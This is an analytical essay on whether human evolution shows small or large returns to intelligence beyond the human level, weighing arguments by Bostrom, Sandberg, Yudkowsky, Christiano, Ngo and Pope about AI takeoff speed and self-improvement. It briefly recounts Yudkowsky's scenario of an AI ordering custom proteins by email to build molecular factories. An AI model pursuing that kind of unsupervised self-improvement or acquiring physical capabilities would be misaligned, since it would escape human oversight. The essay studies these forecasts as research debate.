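Even if selection found the best possible brain for a forager, a different brain could be better for a physicist. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) developed this point into a test for drugs or genetic changes that might enhance people. The test asks why, if the change would be an improvement, people have not already evolved that way. If nobody can answer, the change probably has a hidden drawback. A good answer is that the trade-offs have changed, that people want something other than what selection favoured, or that evolution could not reach the design. Bostrom and Sandberg were writing about human bodies, but these answers also bear on AI.

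**Changed trade-offs.** Many limits on the human brain come from food and childbirth. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. Babies could have been born with smaller heads that grew for longer after birth, but a long, helpless childhood was far more dangerous among foragers than it is now. Bostrom and Sandberg conclude that somewhat more brain growth might benefit people today, because food is plentiful and surgeons can deliver babies by caesarean section.

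AI avoids these limits. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, or roughly 410 kilocalories a day. A forager whose brain used twice as much energy would have to find another 410 kilocalories every day, including in hungry seasons. The same amount of energy costs about 5 cents as electricity, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. AI hardware uses more energy than a brain, but even a chip that draws 1,000 watts uses only about $2.40 of electricity a day. Chips are expensive, though, so AI developers face their own trade-off, because each additional chip must bring in enough money to cover its price.

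The tasks have changed as well. Hunter-gatherers seem to have needed to count only to five or ten. In *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) note that selection has done little to favour formal mathematics specifically, as opposed to general learning. They suggest that fairly minor changes to the brain might greatly improve mathematical ability, perhaps at the expense of smell or navigating by landmarks. Nobody has shown this in people. AI developers can already make that trade by training a system on mathematics and computer code and leaving out smell.

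Natural selection favoured traits that left more descendants, but people want many other things. Suppose that greater mathematical ability would lead someone to have fewer children, even today. She might still want it for her career, or because she finds mathematics beautiful. Bostrom and Sandberg also warn that she should first find out why she would have fewer children, because the reason might be an illness rather than a preference for work over family.

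The same reasoning applies to traits that benefit a group. Bostrom and Sandberg imagine a forager born with unusual compassion, who helps everyone around him but leaves fewer children himself. The inventor whose neighbours copy everything she makes is in a similar position. In both cases, selection works against a trait that would benefit the whole camp.

Developers select AI systems for test performance and sales rather than reproductive success. Tests and sales are imperfect guides to scientific ability, and a developer can build a system that excels at tests and little else. But both measures track useful work more closely than family size does.

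**Limits on what evolution can reach.** Animals build their bodies from proteins in water, so none has a titanium skeleton or a silicon chip, even if it would benefit from one. Natural selection also cannot pass through a worse design to reach a better one. Bostrom and Sandberg think foragers would have been better off without an appendix, which often became infected and could kill them. But people with smaller appendices get appendicitis more often, so selection cannot remove the organ by gradually shrinking it. Selection is also slow, so a useful variant may not have had time to spread.

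Yudkowsky sees signs of such limits in human thinking. Most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, even though their brains contain roughly a hundred trillion connections. He also notes that evolution has produced a freely rotating wheel only a handful of times, because half a wheel is useless, while an engineer can imagine the finished wheel and work backwards.

In *The evolutionary heuristic and rationality techniques*, an online discussion of Bostrom and Sandberg's test, one participant finds the border between changed trade-offs and evolutionary limits fuzzy. AI chips fall under both categories, since they run on a resource that foragers lacked and no animal could have grown them. Bostrom and Sandberg urge caution about claims that evolution failed to produce something, because it has often achieved with primitive means what engineers still cannot do. Bostrom and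 colleagues add that it will be more reasonable to expect people to outdo evolution as technology advances.

Their test explains how foragers could have had the best brain for their circumstances even if much better minds were possible. It does not establish that such minds are possible, or that they would achieve much more. Plentiful energy makes a larger brain worth having, but the gain from enlarging it could still be slight.

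### The least ability that suffices for civilisation

The argument for modest returns also assumes that the curve keeps its shape beyond the human level. An argument from timing suggests that humans are near the minimum intelligence needed to build a civilisation, which makes this assumption harder to believe than if they were near the upper limit of what minds can do.

Culture changes much faster than genes. If hominin brains had kept growing at their average pace, their volume would have increased by less than 0.06 standard deviations in the 10,000 years since farming began. Once a species can accumulate knowledge well enough, it will build cities and laboratories before its brain has time to change much. The first species to do so will therefore have only a little more ability than the task requires. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom concludes that humans are probably the stupidest species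 capable of starting a technological civilisation.

The argument's weak point is the idea that people built a civilisation as soon as they were able to. Farming began independently in several parts of the world, including the Fertile Crescent and Mexico, within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age. Such widely separated populations are unlikely to have evolved the ability to farm at about the same time. A warmer and more stable climate explains the timing better, so people may have been intelligent enough to farm long before they did.

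Even so, they probably did not exceed the minimum by much. In the 300,000 years since *Homo sapiens* appeared, brain growth at the earlier average rate would have added about 1.7 standard deviations, compared with about eleven over the past two million years. Archaeologists have found no sign of farming from the previous warm period, which ended about 115,000 years ago. People may not yet have had the ability to farm, which would fit the finding that skulls reached the modern range of shapes only later. They may equally have had the ability but been too few or lacked the necessary techniques.

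How close people are to the minimum ability needed for civilisation does not determine how far they are from the maximum possible. If no mind could usefully be more than 10% more capable than ours, history up to now would have looked the same, because the first species to build a civilisation would still have been close to the minimum. The timing argument therefore removes one reason to think that people are near a ceiling, but it does not show how much higher ability could go. It does make a low ceiling something of a coincidence, since the minimum and maximum would have to be almost equal.

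The computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, is similarly undecided about whether intelligence can go far beyond the human level. He sees no reason to think that human intelligence is close to a limit, and little reason to think that any limits lie far beyond it. Chess and Go programs have shown that play in those games can improve well beyond the human level, but each game could be a special case.

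Walsh gives other reasons to expect diminishing returns, and they could keep an AI's gains modest, but foragers' family sizes are not evidence for them. If the first round of self-improvement makes an AI 50% more intelligent and each later round adds half as much as the one before, it can improve forever without becoming twice as intelligent as it was at the start. The work needed to solve some problems also grows very quickly with their size. If a problem with *n* parts takes 2*ⁿ* steps, a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more parts in the same time. Walsh acknowledges that such results often concern the worst case and that much of AI consists of finding good shortcuts, although shortcuts have limits too.

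### Able people without science

A stronger case for modest returns is based on what foragers achieved rather than on their fitness. Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, distinguish intelligence, the cognitive capacity of an individual, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems using things such as technological artefacts. They point out that human intelligence has not changed much, so better brains cannot account for most of what people have gained since everyone was a forager.

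Foragers had strong reasons to want progress, since many of their children died young and a failed hunt or a drought could leave everyone hungry. They also had many gifted people. The Population Reference Bureau, a demographic research group, estimates that about nine billion people were born before 8000 BC. If 60% of them reached the age of 15, about 5,400 had one-in-a-million ability. The estimate is very rough, and hunger or illness in childhood may have held many of them back. Still, thousands of exceptionally able people lived in this period, and none of them discovered that microbes cause disease.

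Foragers could hardly have discovered what caused disease, because they had no microscopes, no records of who fell ill in hundreds of other camps and no way to write down the results of experiments. With so little stored knowledge to work on, even much greater reasoning ability would have added little. On this view, an AI also needs knowledge, data and experiments, which superior reasoning alone cannot supply.

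The reply is that a gifted forager had to start from what a few dozen people remembered, whereas an AI can start from libraries, software and scientific databases. Chollet doubted that this would help much. He thought that an AI with a superhuman brain, in a human body in the modern world, would probably achieve no more than a clever person. MIRI replies that an AI need not live like one person, since it could read the whole internet and think far faster than people do. Each new scientist also spends decades learning what earlier ones knew, but a company can copy a trained AI with its knowledge intact.

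Existing data can contain a great deal that people have missed. In 2020 AlphaFold, a program from the AI company DeepMind, predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods could measure them. It had learned from about 170,000 structures that experimenters had worked out over roughly fifty years and made public. No human expert had made such accurate predictions from the same collection, but AlphaFold still depended on the experiments that produced it.

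AlphaFold also shows how much work can remain after an intellectual breakthrough. In 2013 Yudkowsky imagined an AI that solved protein structure prediction, ordered custom-made proteins from laboratories by email and used them to build molecular factories. AlphaFold solved much of the prediction problem, but biologists still have to make molecules and test them in cells, animals and patients. This fits the sceptics' view that an answer on a computer is often only the start of the work, but it is not a fair test of Yudkowsky's scenario, which involved a general AI that could also plan the later steps.

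How much a better mind gains from existing knowledge therefore depends on how much of the remaining work is thinking. Chollet wrote that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers whose brains run 1,000 times faster, who can use computers but cannot do new physics or biology experiments. He guesses that they might make progress 50 times faster, which implies that waiting for computers takes up about 2% of the original time. If waiting took up 20%, they would make progress about five times faster.

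## The argument that human evolution shows large returns for AI

People who expect superhuman AI to achieve a great deal make two arguments from human evolution. Some infer from the growth of the brain over two million years that improvements to a mind keep bringing benefits. Others infer from the gap between humans and chimpanzees that a small change in design can transform what a mind achieves. Yudkowsky has used both inferences, but they face different difficulties.

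### Better designs and larger brains

The first inference rests on the Jevons paradox described earlier. As the brain's design improved, selection enlarged it instead of saving energy. Yudkowsky concludes that more brain tissue still brought more thinking, and more thinking still brought more surviving children.

Yudkowsky uses hot dogs to illustrate how extra brain tissue could have stopped helping. Suppose a meal is a hot dog and a bun, each bun takes 1 unit of work, and the first hot dog takes 1 unit, the second takes 2, and so on. A cook with 54 units can make nine meals, spending 45 on the hot dogs and 9 on the buns. A machine that makes the buns saves 9 units, but the tenth hot dog takes 10, so the cook still can't make a tenth meal. In the same way, improving one part of the brain achieves little if another part scales badly. Since brains grew substantially, no such obstacle can have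 been severe for most of the period in which they grew.

Yudkowsky also uses brain size to argue against the view that each equal gain in intelligence needs exponentially more computing power. Brains grew three- or fourfold, not a hundredfold, between *Australopithecus* and *Homo sapiens*. This is good evidence against that view because it concerns how much brain tissue the change needed, not how many children it brought. But the change also depended on about five million years of improvements to the brain's design, so it does not suggest that extra hardware alone would take an AI very far.

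Hardware and design may also have raised each other's value. An innovation that costs $1 million and improves everything by 1% is a bad purchase for a $10 million company, which gains $100,000, but a good one for a $1 billion company, which gains $10 million. Likewise, a better way of processing information is worth more in a larger brain. Yudkowsky thinks such a feedback loop may have helped drive human evolution, and that an AI might start to improve itself rapidly simply from being run on far more computers. He sees little way to estimate how likely that is.

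### How long each step took

Yudkowsky also uses fossil dates to argue against the idea that each equal step in cognition needed ten times as much selection as the one before. The *Australopithecus* fossil known as Lucy is about 3.2 million years old, and *Homo erectus* appeared about 1.8 million years ago, so the first step took about 1.4 million years. On the tenfold assumption, the next step, to *Homo sapiens*, should have taken about 14 million years, but it took less than 2 million.

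He acknowledges that the two steps may not have been equal, but replies that throat shapes, stone tools and campfires seem to have advanced at a steady or slightly quickening pace. He admits that this is hand-waving. As a rough check, the average brain volumes given earlier rose by 513 ml from *Australopithecus afarensis* to *Homo erectus*, and by another 540 ml from there to ice-age *Homo sapiens*. If the first rise took about 1.4 million years and the second about 1.8 million, growth slowed from about 370 ml per million years to about 300 ml, or from 73% per million years to 28%. But the *erectus* average includes skulls much younger than 1.8 million years, so these figures exaggerate the early growth. If the average were typical of a million years ago instead, growth would have sped up, from about 230 ml per million years to about 540 ml. We therefore can't tell from the volumes whether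 brain growth was slowing down, though on either dating the second step took nowhere near ten times as long as the first. Cognitive capacity may also have grown at a different pace from brain volume, since selection might have needed more and more tissue, or less and less, for the same gain.

Yudkowsky also argues that if cognition had become steadily harder to improve, other species should have nearly caught up while the leader struggled to improve further. This is the case with poison, since many species are poisonous and none has a poison so much better than the others' that it has driven them all out. By the time our ancestors had evolved grammar, chimpanzees should have had time to evolve a simple "protolanguage", roughly words without grammar. Instead, humans are far ahead of every other species.

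The gap between humans and other living apes is weaker evidence for large returns to intelligence than it looks. Humans had near rivals within the past 100,000 years, including Neanderthals and *Homo floresiensis*. If our ancestors displaced them, a species can end up alone without having started far ahead. The ability to copy complicated techniques can also lower fitness until enough others have it, which may have kept chimpanzees from evolving it. Either explanation would leave one species on top, whatever the returns to further gains in intelligence.

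Steady progress over time would also mislead us if selection on the brain had been growing stronger, because each unit of selection would then have been producing less progress. Yudkowsky thinks selection did grow stronger. Scorpions compete partly through their armour, but the more people did with their brains, the more their success depended on having a better one. If selection on brains was a thousand times as intense after *Homo erectus* appeared, the last 1.8 million years could contain as much of it as all of earlier animal evolution.

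He answers that the shrinkage has a limit, because mutations with very small advantages would not have spread. The limit holds even if genetic change in humans sped up a hundredfold after farming began, as a 2007 study he cites suggested. Much of that change probably concerned milk, wheat and skin colour anyway.

### Large rewards for small improvements

The floor applies to fitness, and it applies to cognition only if the same cognitive gain keeps earning the same reproductive reward. It would not if people competed for whichever partner seemed slightly cleverest. To the extent that this happened, Yudkowsky expects less of the advantage to carry over to a machine working on protein folding, where you do "not get an outsized prize for being only slightly better".

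Suppose that twenty mutations spread one after another, each at about the same speed because each gives a 3% reproductive advantage. Suppose also that each adds 10% less cognition than the one before, but fiercer competition for partners keeps the advantage at 3%. If the first adds 1 unit of cognition, the twentieth adds 0.14, and all twenty add 8.8. The next twenty would add only 1.1, though someone who saw only the steady 3% would expect another 8.8.

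This pattern would require the reward for each unit of cognition to rise more than sevenfold over the twenty mutations. Yudkowsky thinks only a "baroque" reading of the fossils would show diminishing returns. But brains would also have grown if people with larger ones were better at impressing partners, whether or not the extra tissue helped anyone solve a practical problem, so brain growth is not independent evidence about these returns.

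Fitness gains can also understate practical gains. When neighbours copy an invention, the inventor's fitness advantage is smaller than the invention's value to the group, so fitness gains could hold steady while practical gains rise. Without a separate measure of how each mutation affected people's thinking, we can't tell which distortion was larger. The floor rules out a rapid collapse in fitness advantages, but it leaves open a wide range of possibilities for cognition.

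### From natural selection to research

To get from fossils to takeoff, Yudkowsky replaces natural selection with the mind that it produced. Let *E* be the total effort that has gone into improving a mind, and let its capacity *c* depend on *E*. Natural selection adds to *E* at a roughly steady rate. An AI that improves itself adds to *E* at a rate that depends on its own capacity, which in the simplest case means

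d*E*/d*t* = *c*

If a self-improving AI's capacity is proportional to its accumulated effort, *E*, its capacity doubles at regular intervals. If capacity is instead the natural logarithm of *E*, it grows more and more slowly. Starting from *E* = 1,000, capacity takes 137 units of time to rise from 6.9 to 7.6, and 250 units to rise by the same amount again. This is why Yudkowsky puts so much weight on the claim that brains did not take ever longer to improve. He expects most self-improving AIs either to get stuck early or to break through into rapid growth.

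The equation assumes that an AI with twice the capacity does twice as much useful research. This is a technological return, which the fossil record doesn't measure. The equation also assumes that researchers face the same difficulties as natural selection. Yudkowsky argues that engineers should find each step at least as easy, because they can hold a whole design in mind and plan several changes ahead. Natural selection started hundreds of millions of years earlier, but it needs thousands of generations to spread a single improvement.

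He would be astonished, for example, if engineers took 80 years to build an AI as intelligent as *Homo erectus* and then needed another 90 to reach *Homo sapiens*. Natural selection took far longer to produce *Homo erectus* from scratch than to get from there to us, and humans share most of their brain structures with chimpanzees. He compares the engineers' delay to baking a cake and then failing to make the icing. He accepts that it could happen if the early steps were much easier for engineers than for natural selection and the last steps only slightly easier, but he sees no evidence of such a difference.

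AI researchers have not followed evolution's order, however. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion when no machine could track an animal over rough ground, which *Homo erectus* could probably do. If AI never passes through a stage like *Homo erectus*, the time between two fossil species is weak evidence about the time between two AI systems. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that no known feature of brains or computers would make intelligence suddenly much harder to improve just above the human level.

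### Genes on one side, reactors on the other

The second inference compares humans with chimpanzees. Roughly 280,000 generations separate us from the common ancestor of the two species, and our brains have the same gross anatomy as theirs, though ours are about three times as large. Yet only humans have built nuclear reactors. If such a small change in brain design made that possible, another change of the same size might bring equally large gains.

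We measure the design change in genes or millilitres of brain, but the result in the output of a whole civilisation. The result also depends on when we look. The two species' brains differed about as much 50,000 years ago as they do today, but the difference in output then amounted to things like fire, spears and clothing. If the gap in output is the return on the design change, the return has grown enormously while the design has stayed nearly the same.

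Under the formula output = *c* × *K* × *N*, the gap in output between humans and chimpanzees is weak evidence about individual capacity. Suppose humanity's output is a billion times that of chimpanzees, and there are 20,000 times as many people as chimpanzees. If each person can use 10,000 times as much knowledge as a chimpanzee, individual capacity accounts for the remaining factor of 5. If each person can use 50,000 times as much, individual capacity accounts for none of the gap. Nobody knows the ratio of knowledge to within a factor of five, or has a good way to measure the output of chimpanzees.

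Yudkowsky recognises the problem and compares it to explaining an investment portfolio's 20% return last year. The more of that return we attribute to the shares, the less we can attribute to the bonds. Similarly, the more we credit large populations and writing for our nuclear weapons, the less we can credit better brains.

### Gains that may come only once

Yudkowsky works through a series of objections and replies. One natural reply is that the factors depend on each other. Even if chimpanzees could transfer skills directly from brain to brain, they probably wouldn't understand linear algebra in a million years, so knowledge could never have accumulated without human intelligence.

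A sceptic can accept this and still argue that language and writing were a one-time gain. Before them, most of what a person worked out was lost when that person died. Afterwards, people could build on each other's thinking across centuries. An AI can't repeat that gain, so making it more intelligent than people would not bring anything like the gain that separated people from chimpanzees.

Yudkowsky answers that people may be only just over the threshold. We share knowledge slowly and lose a great deal of it, whereas an AI could make thousands of copies of an Einstein that shared their thoughts perfectly. The sceptic can reply that the first small step over a threshold may bring most of the gain. Suppose that a person can build on all of her own work and on a share *x* of everyone else's, in a population of *N*:

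usable work = 1 + *xN*

In a population of 100 million, raising *x* from 0 to 1% multiplies usable work about a million times, while raising it from 1% to 100% multiplies it only another hundred times. A thousand people who share 1% can draw on 11 units, more than 100 million people who share nothing. But a thousand people who share everything can draw on 1,001 units, far fewer than 100 million people who share 1%. So even if the sceptic is right that the largest gain is over, a hundredfold gain could still lie ahead.

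Yudkowsky also asks why the printing press, which came long after speech and writing, seems to have brought such large gains if the important threshold was already behind us. This is a good objection to the idea that speech and writing used up all the gains from sharing knowledge. But it does not support the case for better brains, because printing spread knowledge further without changing readers' brains.

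Another version of the one-time argument concerns the range of things people can think about. People can represent the number thirty-seven, which chimpanzees can't. According to the "General Intelligence Theorem" in Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder*, any mind at the human level can think about anything thinkable, so greater intelligence only means faster thinking. The idea resembles the result in computer science that any computer above a very low level of complexity can in principle run any program.

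Yudkowsky finds this much less convincing than the argument from language. An immortal person who never got bored could simulate John von Neumann's brain by hand on an endless strip of paper, and would still not understand von Neumann's mathematics. Some people try and fail to learn linear algebra, so human minds plainly differ in what they can grasp. He admits that every future technology we can imagine seems to be within human understanding, but this is weak evidence because we could hardly imagine one that was not.

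Yudkowsky is willing to believe that our ancestors crossed real thresholds, but less willing to believe that such a young species is already 99% of the way over one instead of 10% or 0.03%. He strongly doubts that every important threshold is behind us. People can't add hardware to their brains, rewrite the code they run on, or carry out a billion steps of reasoning without an error. These are good reasons to expect that better minds are possible, but they come from comparing people with computers and depend little on the history of our ancestors. Yudkowsky himself says that records of past growth can hardly confirm or refute a claim about one-time gains.

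### What selection rewarded

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, accepts that humans leapt ahead of chimpanzees but disputes what this implies for AI. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, he argued that the tasks chimpanzees face have little to do with science, technology or accumulating culture, so it should not be surprising if simple changes would have made them much better at these things. On his account, chimpanzees lack technology because natural selection did not favor technological ability, so their lack of it is not evidence that the ability is hard to build.

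Christiano gives two reasons why selection took so long to reward whatever makes humans dominant. Selection can't favour a trait now because it will help distant descendants later. It also acts mainly on individuals, and an individual gains very little by passing knowledge to the next generation, even if a group that does so will eventually displace its neighbours. *Changing selection pressures argument*, a wiki entry on the debate, adds that selection did at some point begin to reward whatever makes humans dominant, and that this explains why the gap opened so quickly.

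AI developers, by contrast, test and improve their systems for usefulness as they build them. Christiano expects quantities that people are directly trying to improve to change fairly smoothly, and thinks sudden jumps are common in quantities that nobody is trying to improve. A single AI system may suddenly gain an ability because its training begins to reward that ability, but he doubts that the field as a whole gains abilities in this way.

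Christiano's conclusion is about the shape of takeoff, not the size of the returns. He predicted that world output would double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. At recent growth of about 3% a year, output takes about 23 years to double, while doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. Christiano therefore expects AI to transform the economy, but he expects very useful AI to appear before overwhelmingly powerful AI. His argument does not support the view that AI will gain little by surpassing humans.

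### Brains for handaxes

In a written exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky responded to Christiano's essay passage by passage. He granted that the path to general intelligence should look at least somewhat different when developers select for generality, but thought Christiano had overlooked what human evolution shows about the range of possible minds. Selection for chipping handaxes, making water pouches and outwitting other people produced brains that could also design a nuclear plant. Natural selection did this by adding relatively few genes, so he argued that there must be a way to gain a huge range of abilities at once by adding a little to a chimpanzee.

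He called Christiano's case an "argument from ignorance" because it infers smooth progress from the fact that AI development differs from evolution, without specifying what the new curve looks like or why. He also challenged the idea that something nearly as good has nearly as large an effect. No chimpanzee has got a tenth of the way to the Moon, and he knew of no earlier cryptocurrency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions. The reaction in a nuclear pile levels off at a multiplication factor of 0.999 but keeps growing at 1.001.

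Yudkowsky's best point is that the human case is an existence proof. At least one small change in design opened up a vast range of abilities, and people did not need new brains for each new science. But an existence proof can't show how common such changes are. Only a species that evolved intelligence can wonder about its origins, so we would see a leap in our own past even if leaps were extremely rare. Yudkowsky's 2013 paper lists this bias among the things his estimates need to correct for.

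If the chimpanzee comparison holds, an AI slightly short of human generality should also be of little use. In the 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky asked what kind of AI could have a large economic effect and still be unable to improve itself dramatically. By 2026 AI wrote most of Anthropic's code but, according to the company, still could not develop its own successor without human help. That fits Christiano's expectation that developers would get useful systems along the way. It doesn't settle the dispute, because a sudden jump could still follow, and Yudkowsky allowed that somebody might make money from early systems for a while.

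### Would chimpanzees have gained from culture?

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo turned Christiano's reply into two claims and gave each a rough probability. He gave a 50% chance that there are simple changes that would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30% chance that humans will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems.

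He then considered why chimpanzees have so little culture, and how likely each of three explanations was to be the most important:

| Explanation | Ngo's probability |
|---|---|
| Cultural skills are not very useful to a species without near-human general and social skills | 40% |
| Cultural skills would be useful, but selection does not directly favour them | 45% |
| Cultural skills are too complex for such a species to evolve | 15% |

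Only the 45% explanation fits Christiano's account well. If culture instead becomes useful abruptly once other skills are good enough, developers who select for usefulness could see an abrupt jump too. Ngo also had a doubt about the 45%, because animals evolve to help each other, often starting with relatives, and it is odd that early forms of culture did not spread in the same way if they would have been even more valuable.

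His main reason for the 40% is how strongly culture depends on accurate copying. Suppose that each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p* and that the chain ends at the first failure. Counting the original teacher, the expected number of people in the chain who have the skill is

1 / (1 − *p*)

The expected length is 10 people at 90% accuracy, 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%. A small gain in memory or attention might therefore make culture far more useful.

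A reader objected in the comments that skills differ in difficulty. People can copy how to catch a fish more easily than how to build a house, so they might become able to pass on each skill quite suddenly while the total number of skills they could pass on rose gradually. Ngo agreed that this was a good point and that his example was not conclusive. He thought accuracy would matter more when some skills depend on others. If building a boat requires twenty skills and people learn each one correctly 90% of the time, about 12% of learners master all twenty. At 95% accuracy, about 36% do. Accuracy still has to rise quickly for the jump to be sudden, and the example doesn't show how quickly it rose.

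### Would developers miss something simple?

Ngo's figure for the second question is low because researchers can neglect a good idea for a long time. Neural networks, the basis of today's AI, fell out of favour after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book on the limits of simple versions of them. Christiano can reply that sudden jumps are rare in the history of technology, even in fields that overlooked something important. Ngo thinks AI may be different because computing power has grown so fast. An idea that doubles what developers get from their computers adds 1 unit of output when they have 1 and 100 when they have 100, so a later discovery would bring a larger jump. But if ideas and computing power can substitute for each other, steady growth in computing power would smooth out the jumps.

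He adds that developers shape an AI's abilities only indirectly, by choosing a training process that adjusts billions of numbers nobody fully understands. They might train AI on whatever is easiest to measure and hope that the resulting skills carry over to other work. AI development would then be more like natural selection than Christiano supposes.

One commenter calculated that Ngo should have changed his mind more. The chance that both answers are yes is 0.5 × 0.3, or 15%, which seemed to leave an 85% chance that Christiano's reply fails. Ngo answered that, this deep into the argument, he was no longer confident that these were the right questions. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought a yes to the first question would instead favour a sudden takeoff, because if a simple change would greatly improve chimpanzees, a simple change might greatly improve AI too. Since careful readers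 disagree about which answer supports which side, the 85% is weak evidence against Christiano's reply.

Shah also thought Ngo had mistaken what Christiano's argument depends on. In his view, it requires only that AI developers select for something different than natural selection did, not that they be cleverer. He compared evolution to a physics student who comes to need abstract algebra for research on relativity. Her training in physics lets her learn it much faster than most beginners, so a graph of her algebra ability would show a sudden jump while a graph of her physics ability would not. Nobody would say she had overlooked algebra, because she was studying physics. Likewise, selection was favouring reproductive fitness, and a monkey with a little more culture than its neighbours might not have had any more children.

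Ngo proposed a thought experiment in which people breed monkeys over many generations, always choosing those that make the most progress towards a technological civilisation. Shah expected much smoother progress than in human history, at least if the breeders also rewarded early signs of intelligence and culture. Ngo leaned slightly towards thinking that progress would be about as abrupt. Smooth progress would mean that the gap between chimpanzees and humans reflects what natural selection happened to reward, while abrupt progress would mean that it reflects something about minds that AI developers may run into as well.

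### Learning that no longer dies with the learner

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, disputes the idea that an AI's abilities will suddenly grow much faster than its training can account for, as human abilities outran genetic evolution. He points out that animals lose everything they have learned when they die, so only genetic change carries over to the next generation. He attributes the human leap to culture, which preserved some of what people learned.

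His estimate of how much this mattered is deliberately cautious. If a brain adjusts itself twice a second for a 20-year generation, it makes about 1.3 billion adjustments, while genetic evolution takes one step. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn enters the permanent stock of knowledge, culture changes about 100,000 times as fast as genes. On this account, brains improved smoothly, but this made little difference until people could pass on what they had learned.

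The figure treats one generation of selection as a single adjustment, although selection can act on many gene variants at once. If it acted on a thousand, culture would still be more than 100 times as fast. The exact number matters less than Pope's next claim, that AI training has no comparable waste to eliminate. Developers put most of their computing power into one large training run, rather than running billions of steps of learning, deleting the result and keeping only a slight change to the starting design. They usually train each new model from scratch, but the new run is so much larger that reusing the old ones would add little. If each run used ten times as much computing power as the last, all the earlier runs together would come to about 11% of the newest.

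Current AI may still have a smaller version of the problem. What a chatbot works out during a conversation is often lost when the conversation ends, unless the system saves notes or the developer trains on the transcript. An AI that kept everything it learned during use might improve much faster than today's systems, though nobody has shown that this loss is nearly as large as the one Pope describes for animals.

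*We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, a reply to Pope, disputes his account of human evolution. Modern children are far better than chimpanzees at absorbing knowledge, but this capacity may have evolved only once there was a culture to absorb, so we can't infer that it is what set our ancestors apart. Similarly, chihuahuas differ from wolves in many ways, but we don't infer that their ancestors had a hidden surplus of loyalty. If culture and brains evolved together over a long period, Pope's account of one bottleneck and one release is too simple, and so are conclusions about AI that depend on it.

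Pope does not rule out a fast takeoff. He thinks AI could speed up its own development by doing AI research or by seeking out new data, such as results from biological experiments it designs. He expects either process to be less abrupt than the arrival of human culture, and easier to study in advance because early versions already exist. Forecasts of such a takeoff would rest on measurements of AI research, such as the estimates of software returns described earlier, and the gap between chimpanzees and humans would not improve them.

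### What each argument observes and concludes

Each of these arguments passes from a return that somebody can observe, at least roughly, to a different return that matters for AI:

| Argument | Return it observes | Return it concludes about | Missing link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra intelligence brought foragers little, so AI would gain little | Net marginal fitness return near an optimum | Technological and strategic returns above the human level | How output in science, or success in contests, rises with capacity |
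| Brains grew as their design improved, so better minds keep paying off (Yudkowsky) | Fitness return on brain tissue | Technological return to an AI's extra capacity | Evidence that equal gains in fitness came from equal gains in cognition |
| Brains did not take ever longer to improve (Yudkowsky) | Production return on natural selection, judged by brain size and tools | Production return on AI research | Evidence that engineers meet the same difficulties as natural selection |
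| A small change in design separates us from chimpanzees | Total technological return of a species with its knowledge and numbers | Marginal technological return to one AI's extra capacity | The share of the gap due to individual ability |
| Language and writing were one-time gains | Total technological return on sharing knowledge | Marginal technological return above the human level | How far people still are from the limits of sharing and understanding |
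| Selection did not reward technology, but developers reward usefulness (Christiano) | Fitness return on cultural skills before culture was common | How smoothly the technological return on AI grows | Evidence that selecting for usefulness produces useful AI at every stage |
| Culture saved learning that used to die with the learner (Pope) | Production return on culture compared with genes | Production return on AI training | Evidence that AI has no large bottleneck of its own |
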